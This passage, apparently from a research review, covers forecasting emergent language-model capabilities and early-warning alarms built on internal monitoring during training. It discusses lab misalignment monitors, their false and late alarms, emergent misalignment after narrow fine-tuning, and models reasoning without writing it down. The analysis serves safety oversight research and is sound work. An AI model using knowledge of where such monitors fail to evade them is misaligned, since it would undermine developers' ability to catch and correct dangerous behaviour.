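3. For each amount of data, find the pretraining loss at which performance begins to rise.
4. Fit a curve to how that point moves, and extend it down to the few examples that a prompt contains.

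For the third step, they model performance as

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, and A is how quickly performance improves. E is the point of emergence. A model whose loss is above E performs at the guessing level, and performance rises as loss falls below E. For the fourth step, they assume that E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

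E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Suppose α is 1 and the point of emergence is a loss of 2.3 with 10,000 examples and 2.1 with 500. The curve then puts it at about 1.8 for a prompt with five examples. The developer would expect the ability to appear when a model's loss reaches about 1.8, and could use the usual scaling law for loss to estimate how much compute that takes.

They tested the method on four benchmarks with OpenLLaMA, a family of openly released models. They fitted the curves using only 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, then compared the forecasts with results from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. All four forecasts came within 0.1 of the true loss. To test how far ahead the method could forecast, they removed the strongest 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and tried again. The forecasts still worked with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model had used on MMLU, 3.9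 times less on grade-school maths problems, 2.3 times less on judging grammar, and 1.9 times less on common-sense questions.

With a reach of four, the developer needs a model trained with about a quarter of the compute at which the ability appears. With a reach of 1.9, they need one trained with more than half that compute.

Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, the APPS programming benchmark. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. They forecast that the ability would appear at a loss 0.15 lower, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger model from the same series to test the forecast. Their criterion for success also seems generous at this scale. If a loss difference of 0.15 separates 70 billion parameters from 325 billion, an error of 0.1 could put the threshold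 off by a factor of nearly three in model size.

The researchers don't know why fine-tuning has this effect. It might speed up a change that further pretraining would have caused, or bring out an ability the model already has. They also expect the method to work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those AI agents perform, because fine-tuning on limited data often fails to improve a model's general abilities.

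### One run among many possible runs

All these forecasts treat a model's size or loss as if it determined what the model can do. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that chance can matter too. They trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data.

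At many sizes, the results were bimodal, with some models succeeding and others failing. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success. But the average accuracy and the share of models scoring above 20% rose gradually, apart from one abrupt change between two layers and three. Hardly any run with fewer than three layers succeeded. In a similar counting task, some seeds produced a sudden jump with size and others a nearly straight line. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring did not create them.

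Suppose 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of training runs succeed at five increasing model sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size might see two failures followed by three successes, and conclude that the ability has a threshold at the third size. Another researcher could repeat the experiment and find the threshold at a different size. Even several failures at one size are weak evidence that models of that size can't succeed, because if each run has a 30% chance of success, five runs will all fail about 17% of the time.

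Training many large models from scratch would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with existing Qwen2.5 models. They randomised the last attention layer and the output layer, then trained the models further on text that included some MMLU questions. With the same data, 80 versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, while versions of the 1.5-billion model consistently scored at or above chance. This is weaker evidence than the addition results because the models kept most of what they had already learned, and much of the split came from whether they relearned to answer in multiple-choice format.

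In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied language models trained from scratch, with ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence. All ten models learned the task at both 160 and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned it earlier on average. When the researchers copied attention patterns from a checkpoint just after a model learned the task into the checkpoint just before, the earlier checkpoint could often do the task too. The randomness therefore seems to lie in when, or whether, a model learns the right attention patterns.

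A lab usually trains its largest model only once, so even a perfect forecast of the distribution would give it only a probability for that run. If smaller models imply a 30% chance of a dangerous ability, the lab can't tell from them whether its own run will produce it. This uncertainty is greatest near the threshold, because larger models succeed more reliably. Internal monitoring has an advantage here, since Howe's alarm distinguished between runs that differed only in their random starting point, which no forecast based on size could do.

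### Forecasting scores from compute

Forecasts are more accurate once models have begun to do a task. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted benchmark scores directly from training compute C:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. A and α are constants fitted for each benchmark. If α is 0.2, for example, 6.7 times as much compute would raise Q from 0.4 to about 0.53.

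They fitted the formula to smaller runs and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on grade-school maths. But they fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, since lower scores were too noisy. The method can therefore predict how well a larger model will do on a task that smaller ones have begun to manage, but it has not been shown to predict when models will start to succeed at a task that smaller ones fail completely.

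The same limit applies to the best-known forecast of this kind, in which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Snell and colleagues point out that the smaller models could already partly do this task. Their own method predicts abilities that have not yet appeared, but only for models trained with up to about four times the compute.

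*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network trained on results from public checkpoints. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for fitted logistic curves. The network uses a model's accuracy from earlier in training, so it provides notice during a run. It could also miss sudden jumps and still have a low average error, because a task that stays at chance for most of training is easy to predict until accuracy jumps.

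Changes in training methods can make an older forecast too low. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how well models score after post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed. They fitted these limits to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models above the limit was within 2 percentage points of the intended 2%. On difficult maths problems, the limit kept rising, as newer models outscored earlier ones with the same compute. Zhang and colleagues tested only amounts of compute that the earlier models had covered, so their results show more about newer models than about larger ones.

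Forecasting the effects of post-training can require data from the large model. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted a scaling law to models with up to 32 billion parameters. The law matched a 72-billion-parameter model only after the researchers calibrated two of the law's parameters for that model.

Small experiments also have to be done thoroughly. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. Small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. When the researchers tried only 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no reliable law. With 256, the law predicted the larger model's loss accurately. For even larger models, laws fitted to different samples of runs gave widely different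 predictions.

Loss is also only a stand-in for ability. According to Lourie and colleagues, models with the same loss have the same abilities only if they trained on the same data. If a developer trains the large model on different data from the small ones, equal loss no longer implies equal ability. Forecasting abilities directly is also hard, because an earlier survey they cite found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

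### Forecasting compared with internal monitoring

| | Forecasting from smaller models | Monitoring a model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| When notice comes | Before the large run, if suitable smaller models exist | During the run |
| Notice shown so far | 2 to 4 times the compute for abilities that have not appeared | For induction, about the last 16% of learning time, in small models |
| Main cost | Training and fine-tuning smaller models | Frequent measurements during the large run |
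| Knowledge needed | A test of the ability, and often training examples | A signal known to come before the ability |
| Differences between runs | Gives odds | Can follow the run in question |

Forecasting before training avoids the shrinkage problem seen in Billa's results, because the developer has the forecast before the larger model starts learning, no matter how quickly that model learns.

Forecasting is also limited, because forecasts from a smaller model extend only to some multiple of its compute. Suppose a developer's next model will use ten times as much compute as its last, and forecasts extend to four times. Forecasts from the last model then can't cover an ability that appears at the end of the new run. The developer would have to train an intermediate model with a quarter of the new run's compute, which is expensive if the only purpose is a forecast. Much smaller models are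 cheaper. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run with a billion parameters costs as much as 1,024 runs with 34 million. But those small runs help only if forecasts from them can extend to the new model.

Both approaches require someone to choose the ability in advance. Fine-tuning models on a dangerous task also requires examples of it, often several hundred, and producing them may be risky. Internal monitoring can work without examples, but only if researchers already understand what the ability depends on, as they do for induction.

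A developer could also apply Snell and colleagues' method to early checkpoints of the large run. The team found that models of different sizes performed about equally well at the same pretraining loss, even after fine-tuning, so checkpoints from a single run can replace separate smaller models. If an ability would appear at the end of the run and the reach were still about four, the forecast could come roughly a quarter of the way through, leaving far more time than Howe's alarm did. But Snell and colleagues could check forecasts only for models of up to 13 billion parameters, and nobody has shown whether the reach stays at four in larger models or shrinks as well.

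## False alarms and alarms that come too late

Monitoring a model's internals during training helps a developer only if the alarm fires before an ability appears and doesn't fire when the ability won't appear. Most studies of precursors have tested only whether the signal comes first. Suppose an ability appears in 10 of 100 training runs, and a signal fires before all 10. If the signal also fires in half of the other 90 runs, the ability follows only 18% of alarms (10 of 55). If it fires in 5% of those 90 runs, the ability follows about 69% of alarms. Someone who looked only at the 10 runs where the ability appeared could not tell these two signals apart.

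Billa's collapse has this problem, since it also occurred in a Pythia model that never kept the ability to do logical deduction.

### Longer notice, more false alarms

A developer can usually get earlier alarms by lowering the threshold, but more of them will be false. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, measured this trade-off in small transformers learning modular addition. They tracked the probabilities a network gave to the right answers on 100 training examples. They fitted a linear rule to how these probabilities changed over a short window, and measured the rule's error. This error tends to rise around the time a network groks.

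The table shows three alarms based on this misfit, tested on 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not.

| Alarm fires when the misfit exceeds | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the run's baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times, in two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not reported |

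The misfit had an AUROC of about 0.93, meaning that a randomly chosen run that grokked would have a higher score than a randomly chosen run that didn't about 93% of the time. Yet the middle alarm, the researchers' main rule, fired in half of the runs that never grokked. With so few successes, the median lead could plausibly be anywhere from 142 to 2,426 steps. On another set of random seeds, the same rule hardly ever fired and caught no grokking runs.

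Some of these false alarms may have been correct but early, because training stopped at 6,000 steps and a network that had not grokked by then might have done so later.

A threshold set relative to a run's own baseline can also cause false alarms, because a tenfold rise from almost nothing may be noise. Xu's commutator alarm has a fixed minimum to guard against this.

### Howe's grokking benchmark

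Howe groups failed runs by why they failed. Some stopped too early, so an alarm in them may be right. Others learned a structure that can't produce the ability, and a third group was designed so that the ability could not form. He counts alarms in the last two groups as false. He also requires at least five failed runs in the set used to tune an alarm and five in the set used to test it. He adopted this rule after he tuned against a single failed run and got a meaningless result.

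He developed these methods on 466 grokking runs, including transformers learning modular arithmetic and simpler networks learning to recognise handwritten digits. In some runs he intervened in training, for example by holding the overall size of the weights fixed. These interventions changed the time to grokking by up to a factor of 100.

One alarm that combined several measures gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on held-out runs, about 60% of the grokking delay. It raised no false alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure. In new runs with predictions fixed in advance, it gave 18,000 steps of warning.

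False alarms were much harder to avoid on the arithmetic runs, where some networks formed the structure they needed but never generalised. No alarm that Howe tried could keep false alarms below 5%, because these failed networks showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks did before they grokked. This is a serious problem for progress measures in general, since a network can make real progress towards an ability and never acquire it.

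Another signal used the spectrum of the network's activity and could be computed without the correct answers. It at first gave 34,200 steps of warning, but when he tested it on new runs, it fired in networks that never grokked. It turned out to respond mainly to his interventions in training, which had coincided with grokking in the earlier runs.

### A language built to cause false alarms

For the induction experiments, Howe first trained 15 models that could not learn the skill, ten on text without repetition and five with only one layer. The previous-token alarm never fired in any of them. In the ten models trained on text without repetition, the score peaked between 0.036 and 0.061, below the threshold of 0.10.

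He had expected the previous-token head to form in those ten models anyway. It didn't, because the next token in his artificial language depended only on the current one, and looking back one token further helped only if the text repeated. The precursor wasn't useful to those models either, which made this an easy test for the alarm.

He then designed a language in which the next token also depended on the token before the current one. In this language, a previous-token head improves ordinary prediction even in a model that can't learn induction. The alarm fired in all 10 runs where the model was blocked from learning induction, between steps 650 and 4,400. Small early gains in copying were also unreliable on their own, giving brief false alarms in 2 of 10 runs where the model could learn induction.

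An alarm that required both signals at the same evaluation gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs. In the 10 runs that learned induction, it came a median of 1,900 steps before the change, and the alarms came in exactly the same order as the changes. Howe specified this combination before training the models, so he did not pick it to fit the results.

The combined alarm probably works because its two signals cover different parts of the process. A previous-token head is one necessary component, and gains in copying suggest that the model is starting to use it for induction. But the alarm depends partly on behaviour, so a developer would need a test sensitive enough to detect small gains in copying, as well as access to the right attention head.

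Across all of Howe's experiments, the combined alarm gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. That is good evidence that the false-alarm rate is low, but 33 runs are too few to show that it is below 5%. If the true rate were 9%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in that many runs. With only 10 runs, the chance would be about the same even if the true rate were 26%. Ruling out a rate of 5% with the same confidence would take 59 blocked runs without a false alarm.

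### Accurate detection without notice

An alarm that avoids false alarms can still come too late. Howe's loss alarm gave a median of only 50 steps of notice, even though he chose the best threshold with hindsight. Forecast ranges based on this alarm were accurate because the timing of a change is easy to predict once it has almost started. Howe had planned to compare the loss alarm with the previous-token alarm by rank correlation alone, on which the two tied. He now considers that plan a mistake and reports the amount of notice alongside the correlation.

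The 2026 monitor for emergent misalignment has the same weakness. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* studied this in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers found seven directions in the activations that correspond to traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every 10 training steps, they measured how far the activations had moved along these directions. A predictor trained on other fine-tuning runs estimated the rate of harmful answers from this movement, and the alarm fired when the estimate passed 6%.

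The monitor caught 213 of the 217 checkpoints at which the true rate was above 6%, and wrongly flagged only 5 of the other 251. But in most of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it fired only when the rate crossed 6%. Its median lead was zero steps and its mean lead was 0.4. A lead shorter than 10 steps could have fallen between checkpoints, but a monitor that checks every 10 steps would have missed it too.

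All five wrongly flagged checkpoints came from runs that later became dangerous. Scoring each checkpoint separately counts these flags as errors, although a developer who wanted advance notice would welcome them. A monitor tuned to match the model's current state perfectly at every checkpoint would never give early warning. When scored by run, the monitor gave no false alarms in the 12 runs that stayed below 6%.

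The researchers also ran a close equivalent of Howe's blocked runs, fine-tuning models on the same questions about extreme sports with either dangerous or safe answers. Safe training moved activations 72% as far as dangerous training did in Llama models and 65% as far in Qwen models, so an alarm based on the amount of movement could easily have given a false alarm. The monitor using all seven directions flagged 0.9% of the safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones.

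### Alarms within a single response

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between detection and warning most clearly. It studies alarms that fire while a model writes, using responses that fall into a loop and repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. The researchers marked the token where each loop began, so they could measure whether an alarm came before or after that point. Warning time is counted here in tokens rather than training steps, but scoring the alarms raises the same difficulties.

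Linear probes were trained on the activations of three models, with each threshold set so that at most 5% of healthy responses in a separate set would trigger an alarm. On Mistral, the standard probe caught 99% of looping responses, but only 26% of its alarms came before the loop, and the median alarm came 108 tokens after the loop began. On Apertus and Llama, the probes caught essentially every loop, and the median alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began.

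On Mistral, 26% of the probe's alarms came before the loop, compared with 17% of random alarms, so the probe is only a modest improvement over chance.

A rule that only checks whether a response has reached the length limit had an AUROC of at least 0.998 for all three models, because every looping response runs to the limit. But the rule typically fired about 3,000 to 3,700 tokens after the loop began. AUROC was also a poor guide for choosing between probes that did give warning. De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 probes by AUROC, and the ranking agreed only weakly with how much of the text just before a loop each probe flagged in new responses.

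The probes may have longer leads on Apertus and Llama partly because they are measuring length, since loops in these models usually start after a healthy response would have ended. Something similar could happen during training, where any signal that rises steadily with the number of steps will seem to predict an ability that usually appears late.

### When the training recipe changes

An alarm tuned on one kind of run may fail on another. Howe tuned several alarms on ordinary runs of the digit-recognition task, then tested them on runs where he had interfered with training. An alarm based on the size of the weights gave a median notice of zero steps, because his interventions held the weights at sizes where ordinary networks never generalise. The combined alarm that had given 10,400 steps of notice also failed, because it relied on weight size to avoid false alarms and the interventions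 had changed how weight size related to generalisation.

A simpler probe for the structure the network needed still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of notice. But such probes are prone to false alarms when a network forms the structure and never generalises. Howe got the best results by combining the probe with a check that weight sizes were in a range where earlier experiments had shown that generalising was possible. This combined alarm gave 12,400 steps of notice and missed no runs. Thresholds tuned on either digits or arithmetic still didn't work for the other.

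The misalignment monitor had similar trouble. Its main version missed every dangerous checkpoint when the researchers applied it unadjusted to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 16% after they recalibrated it on that model. They had developed the monitor on models fine-tuned by training a small set of added parameters. When they trained all of a model's parameters instead, the unadjusted monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints.

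Probes can also go out of date during a single training run. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) fitted a probe to a language model before further training on programming tasks. The probe's accuracy fell from 86% to 71% during that training, while the accuracy of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79%.

False alarms and late alarms complicate comparisons between small and large models. If the same threshold produces more false alarms in a larger model, it may also fire earlier and make the warning time look longer. If the signal is weaker in the larger model, the alarm may fire late, even though a recalibrated threshold would have given as much warning as in the smaller model.

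### Is a readable answer a warning?

A linear probe can sometimes read the right answer from a model's activations before the model learns to give it. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found this in Pythia models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. One task was to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" or "is". At training step 512, a probe on the larger model's activations got 93% of such cases right, while the model itself got 50%, no better than guessing. The figures for the smaller model were 97% and 50%. The models' own answers had improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint compared, so the probe was ahead by one checkpoint. The data can't show the lead more precisely.

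They trace part of this gap to the output layer, which turns the model's final activations into a score for each token. Early in training, this layer may not yet have learned to use information that the activations contain. To test this, they trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in how fast the output layer learned. The early gap was larger when this layer learned more slowly. It closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and by step 2,048 at a quarter of that rate. The models finished with nearly the same loss, so a probe's lead can depend on a training setting that makes little difference to the finished model. However, each setting was run only once.

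High probe accuracy can also come from the probe's own training. Before the 6.9-billion-parameter model had learned anything, probes already scored 86% to 89% on tasks comparing two numbers, so an alarm set at 80% would have fired at step 0. A probe can learn each number's value from its token, even if the model can't compare the two. Billa gives a similar explanation for high probe scores in his untrained networks.

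The model may also never use the information the probe detects. At the end of training, a probe on the 6.9-billion-parameter model could almost always identify the smaller of two numbers, but the model chose it only 45% of the time. In another test, the 1-billion-parameter model had to choose between "likes" and "like" after phrases such as "The author that admires the senators". The probe started near chance and reached 100% accuracy at step 512, when the model was right only 22% of the time. The model improved to 55% at step 2,000 and 79% at the end of training. The probe therefore gave long notice if success means 75% accuracy, but a false alarm if it means 90%.

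Ravulapalli and Chadha object more fundamentally that the model's output may contain the same information as the probe. Suppose a model scores two options and always gives the first a 0. It gives the second −1 when that option is correct and −2 when it is wrong, so it always chooses the first. A probe that reads the correct answer from the activations would seem to have found hidden knowledge, even though anyone could work out the answer from the second score.

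One study of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model compared a probe, which is a classifier trained on the model's final activations, with a classifier trained on its scores for the possible answers. On questions that the fully trained model got wrong, the study found no clear difference between the two. Both did poorly, at 14% and 18% accuracy, so a better probe might still find information that the scores lack. But before relying on a probe, a developer should check whether output probabilities, which are easier to record, give the same warning.

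A large gap in accuracy also doesn't guarantee a long lead. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's main task, a model reads six pairs of names and tasks, then some distracting text, and must recall the task paired with one of the names. During training of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, probe accuracy rose from 26% to 97%, while the model's own accuracy reached 61%. The gap widened as training continued, but the researchers could not show that the probe began to improve earlier. They estimated that the model's answers started to improve after about 15% more training steps than the probe did, with a plausible range from 21% fewer to 63% more. The probe was already better than guessing at the first checkpoint, so its improvement began at some unknown point before then.

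### Does the gap change with size?

When the task was recalling name-task pairs, probes were more accurate on larger models. On Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, accuracy ended close to the one-in-six rate expected from guessing among the pairs. On models with 1 billion parameters or more, a probe fixed at a middle layer reached 65% to 71%. A probe could therefore give no warning on this task in the smaller models, which is the opposite of what would happen if warnings disappeared as models grew.

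The final gaps reported by He and colleagues show no consistent trend. The table gives probe accuracy minus the model's own accuracy at the end of training, in percentage points.

| Task | 1 billion parameters | 6.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| "The keys to the cabinet are/is" | 0 | 0 |
| "The author that admires the senators likes/like" | 21 | 25 |
| "The author that the senators admire likes/like" | 13 | 10 |
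| Choosing the larger number | 55 | 37 |
| Choosing the smaller number | 40 | 55 |
| Judging a comparison true or false | 48 | 48 |

*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared 16 finished models and found a gap of about 10 to 15 points between probe and model accuracy on two counting tasks at every size. The shrinking probe gains that Billa found in his much smaller models therefore don't seem to be a general rule. However, part of the gap in small models may come from trouble with the answer format, which would make the comparison across sizes less reliable. None of these comparisons measures whether the lead time gets shorter, since a probe can be far more accurate than the model at the end of training without having improved any earlier.

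### A test that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would measure the same signal before the same ability appears in models of several sizes, such as 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters. Induction is a good starting point because Howe has already tested his combined alarm on a language designed to make it fail. Researchers should fix the criterion for success in advance and date the change by both accuracy and the probability of the right answer, so that the result doesn't depend on one measure.

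The test needs two sets of training runs. In one, every model size would use the same data, batch size, learning rate and warm-up, to isolate the effect of size. In the other, each size would use the settings that suit it best, to show what a developer is likely to see. If the warning's lead time shrank as models grew only in the second set, the cause would be the settings.

An experiment needs more runs to detect a smaller change. Across Howe's runs, the lead was typically about 16% of learning time, and its spread suggests a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. If the spread were similar at every model size, 30 runs at each of two sizes should usually reveal a fall from 16% to 14%. Five runs at each would be enough to reveal a fall to 8%.

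Measurements must also be frequent. Checking the model every 1% of the expected learning time would be enough to distinguish leads of 16% and 8%. For an ability that appears at step 5,000, this means a reading every 50 steps. The researchers could record only the scores for most readings and save full checkpoints less often.

Each model size also needs its own blocked runs. Removing repetition from the training text works at any size, but a model limited to one layer can't be compared fairly with deeper ones. The text should still make the previous-token head useful, as the language that caused false alarms in all 10 blocked runs did, because the test would otherwise be too easy.

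The researchers should then set separate alarm thresholds so that the false-alarm rate is the same at every size, say 5%. A single threshold could mislead because a larger model has more attention heads that could cross it by chance. With fewer than 20 blocked runs for setting the threshold, one false alarm would put the rate above 5%. Confirming the rate would take at least 59 new runs at each size. That is feasible for small models but would take a lot of compute at a billion parameters, where the researchers might have to accept a less certain rate.

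An internal signal could be compared with two simple alarms, one based on the training loss and one that fires at a fixed step chosen from earlier runs of the same size. The signal improves on them only if it gives more notice than the loss alarm and predicts when the change will happen in each run better than the fixed-step alarm.

If the lead stayed near 16% at every model size, warning time would be changing in proportion to learning time. If the percentage fell as models grew in the runs with matched settings, that would be strong evidence that size itself shortens the warning. The signal could also become less reliable in larger models, so that getting the same amount of warning would mean accepting a higher false-alarm rate.

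The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment on a task that larger models learn sooner, such as modular arithmetic, because induction appeared after about the same number of tokens in Pythia models of different sizes. They would need to include blocked runs that form the same early structures but never generalise.

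## What monitoring a model's internals can offer in a large training run

Suppose a model acquires a dangerous capability on day 60 of a training run. If the alarm fires 84% of the way to that point, as it did for induction in Howe's small models, the developer gets about nine and a half days of notice. Whether that is enough depends on how soon somebody sees the alarm and how long they take to interpret it.

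If staff read the monitor once a week, an alarm could go unseen for up to seven days. Three days of analysis would then use up the rest of the notice. In general,

time left to act = share × T − wait − analysis

Here the share is the lead divided by learning time, T is the day the capability appears, and the wait is the delay before anyone reads the alarm. The table assumes that T is day 60 and analysis takes three days.

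| How often staff read the monitor | Lead of 15.7% (9.4 days) | Half that lead (4.7 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly, longest wait | 0.6 days too late | 5.3 days too late |
| Weekly, average wait | 2.9 days left | 1.8 days too late |
| Daily, longest wait | 5.4 days left | 0.7 days left |
| Continuously | 6.4 days left | 1.7 days left |

Continuous monitoring recovers the time lost to waiting, but if the share halves, less than two days remain to act. Notice would also fall to 4.7 days if the share stayed the same and the model acquired the capability on day 30. If both happened, notice would fall to 2.4 days, less than the analysis takes. However, a lead that shrinks in training steps might not shrink in days, because each step may take longer in a larger model.

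The developer would not know that the capability would appear on day 60. Howe's blind-tested range for its arrival is 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, or between day 56 and day 69 here. A cautious developer would plan for day 56, which cuts the notice to about five and a half days.

The alarm would give far less notice of induction itself. Xu found that most induction heads in models with about a billion active parameters formed within the first 2% of training. In a 60-day run, that is the first 29 hours, so a 15.7% lead would be about four and a half hours. A nine-day lead is possible only for an ability that appears late in a long run, and Howe has not tested his alarm on such an ability.

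### Obstacles in a large run

Most of the capabilities that worry developers have no known precursor. Howe's methods can score a proposed precursor but can't find one. Barez and colleagues describe two other cases in which an internal structure formed before an ability. In one, attention patterns that follow sentence structure appeared before a model improved on a grammar test, and suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement. In the other, the components that recall facts formed while the model's factual knowledge was barely improving. Both cases involve basic language abilities, which are much simpler than planning a cyberattack or designing a pathogen.

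For some abilities, there may be no single component worth monitoring. The survey describes controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually became better at induction. Their effects added up, and the sharp change appeared only in the total. A monitor that checks whether any one head has crossed a threshold could miss such a change.

Developers also have no failed runs for comparison. They train their largest model only once, so they can't measure how often the alarm would go off by mistake. Howe thinks a library of blocked runs is the most useful thing laboratories could take from his work.

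Something close to a blocked run already exists at 6.9 billion parameters. Barez and colleagues describe a project called Deep Ignorance, in which researchers removed text related to dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. The resulting models did not acquire that knowledge. The researchers wanted to make models safer, but similar runs could show whether an alarm for biological knowledge stays off when a model never acquires it.

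Another problem is that developers often change the data mixture or lower the learning rate partway through a run. If a lower learning rate stretched the lead in the 60-day example by a factor of 2.27, as halving the rate did in Howe's runs, the notice would grow from 9.4 days to about 21. A developer who saw no sudden change in capability by day 69 might then wrongly dismiss the alarm. Howe recommends testing a monitor again after any change that could affect how quickly the model learns.

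The 84% figure also remains unexplained. Until someone explains it or measures it in larger models, a developer has no good reason to choose one column of the table over the other.

Models can also lose abilities. The smallest Pythia model Howe examined learned induction, but its induction score had fallen from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. A developer who ran one test after an alarm and found nothing would therefore have to keep testing.

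### Detecting a change without a known precursor

A developer who doesn't know a change's precursor can still try to detect the change as it happens. Barez and colleagues call overall loss the crudest tool for this because most transitions are too small to show up in it.

A measure aimed at one ability is more sensitive than overall loss. To track how well a model uses earlier text, for example, researchers subtract its loss on the 50th token of a passage from its loss on the 500th. This removes most of the effect of general language skill and leaves the benefit of the extra context. The score shows the formation of induction heads far more clearly than overall loss does.

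Such a measure works only for an ability that someone has chosen to track. A method called POLCA doesn't require that choice. It follows the loss on individual training examples, splits each change in loss into separate directions of learning, and groups examples that improve in similar ways. It detected concepts that models learned abruptly, even though the overall loss curve showed no sign of them. The method could therefore reveal an ability that nobody thought to test for, but only after the model had started to improve at it.

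Another candidate is the local learning coefficient, which measures how many ways a network's parameters can change without raising the loss much. In transformers, estimates of it shift at about the same time as known stages of development. But researchers matched the shifts to those stages after training. According to Barez and colleagues, nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition.

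### How laboratories use internal monitoring now

AI companies already monitor the internals of their largest models, but mainly to catch misbehaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says his team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work. The team now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

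One reason to monitor a model's internals is that models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading a model's output. His team has had more success with tools that translate internal activity into text, and Anthropic now uses such tools in its production monitors. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

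*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system that also starts with probes on a model's activations. An AI reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation follow before people respond. The system is meant to catch misalignment and unauthorised actions early enough for someone to step in.

These monitors could stop a model in the middle of a harmful action, but stopping an action is different from warning of an ability the model doesn't yet have. The emergent-misalignment monitor, for instance, had a median lead of zero.

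The change of direction may even slow the search for precursors, because the best-tested one so far, the previous-token head, came from reverse-engineering induction heads. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, December 2025) describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cautions in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. It also expects that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

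### When safety frameworks call for tests

A company's safety framework is its published policy on when to assess a model for dangerous capabilities and what to do about them. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on 2 December. The policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

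The deadlines depend on deployments and on the company's own judgements, so a capability that appears on day 60 of a training run does not by itself trigger one. The 30 days allowed for an internal model are more than three times the notice in the example. The reporting rules are not based on any particular lead time. The policy also does not set the tests in advance, because Anthropic thinks it is too early to specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

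Earlier versions were more specific, calling for tests every three months and a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model that passed should still be below the danger level after a sixfold scale-up. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reported that its latest tests had finished three days late, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing staff. It also admitted that it could not predict the buffer with confidence. A sixfold buffer is larger than the two- to fourfold reach that Snell and colleagues later showed for forecasts based on fine-tuning.

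Anthropic thought this posed little risk because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

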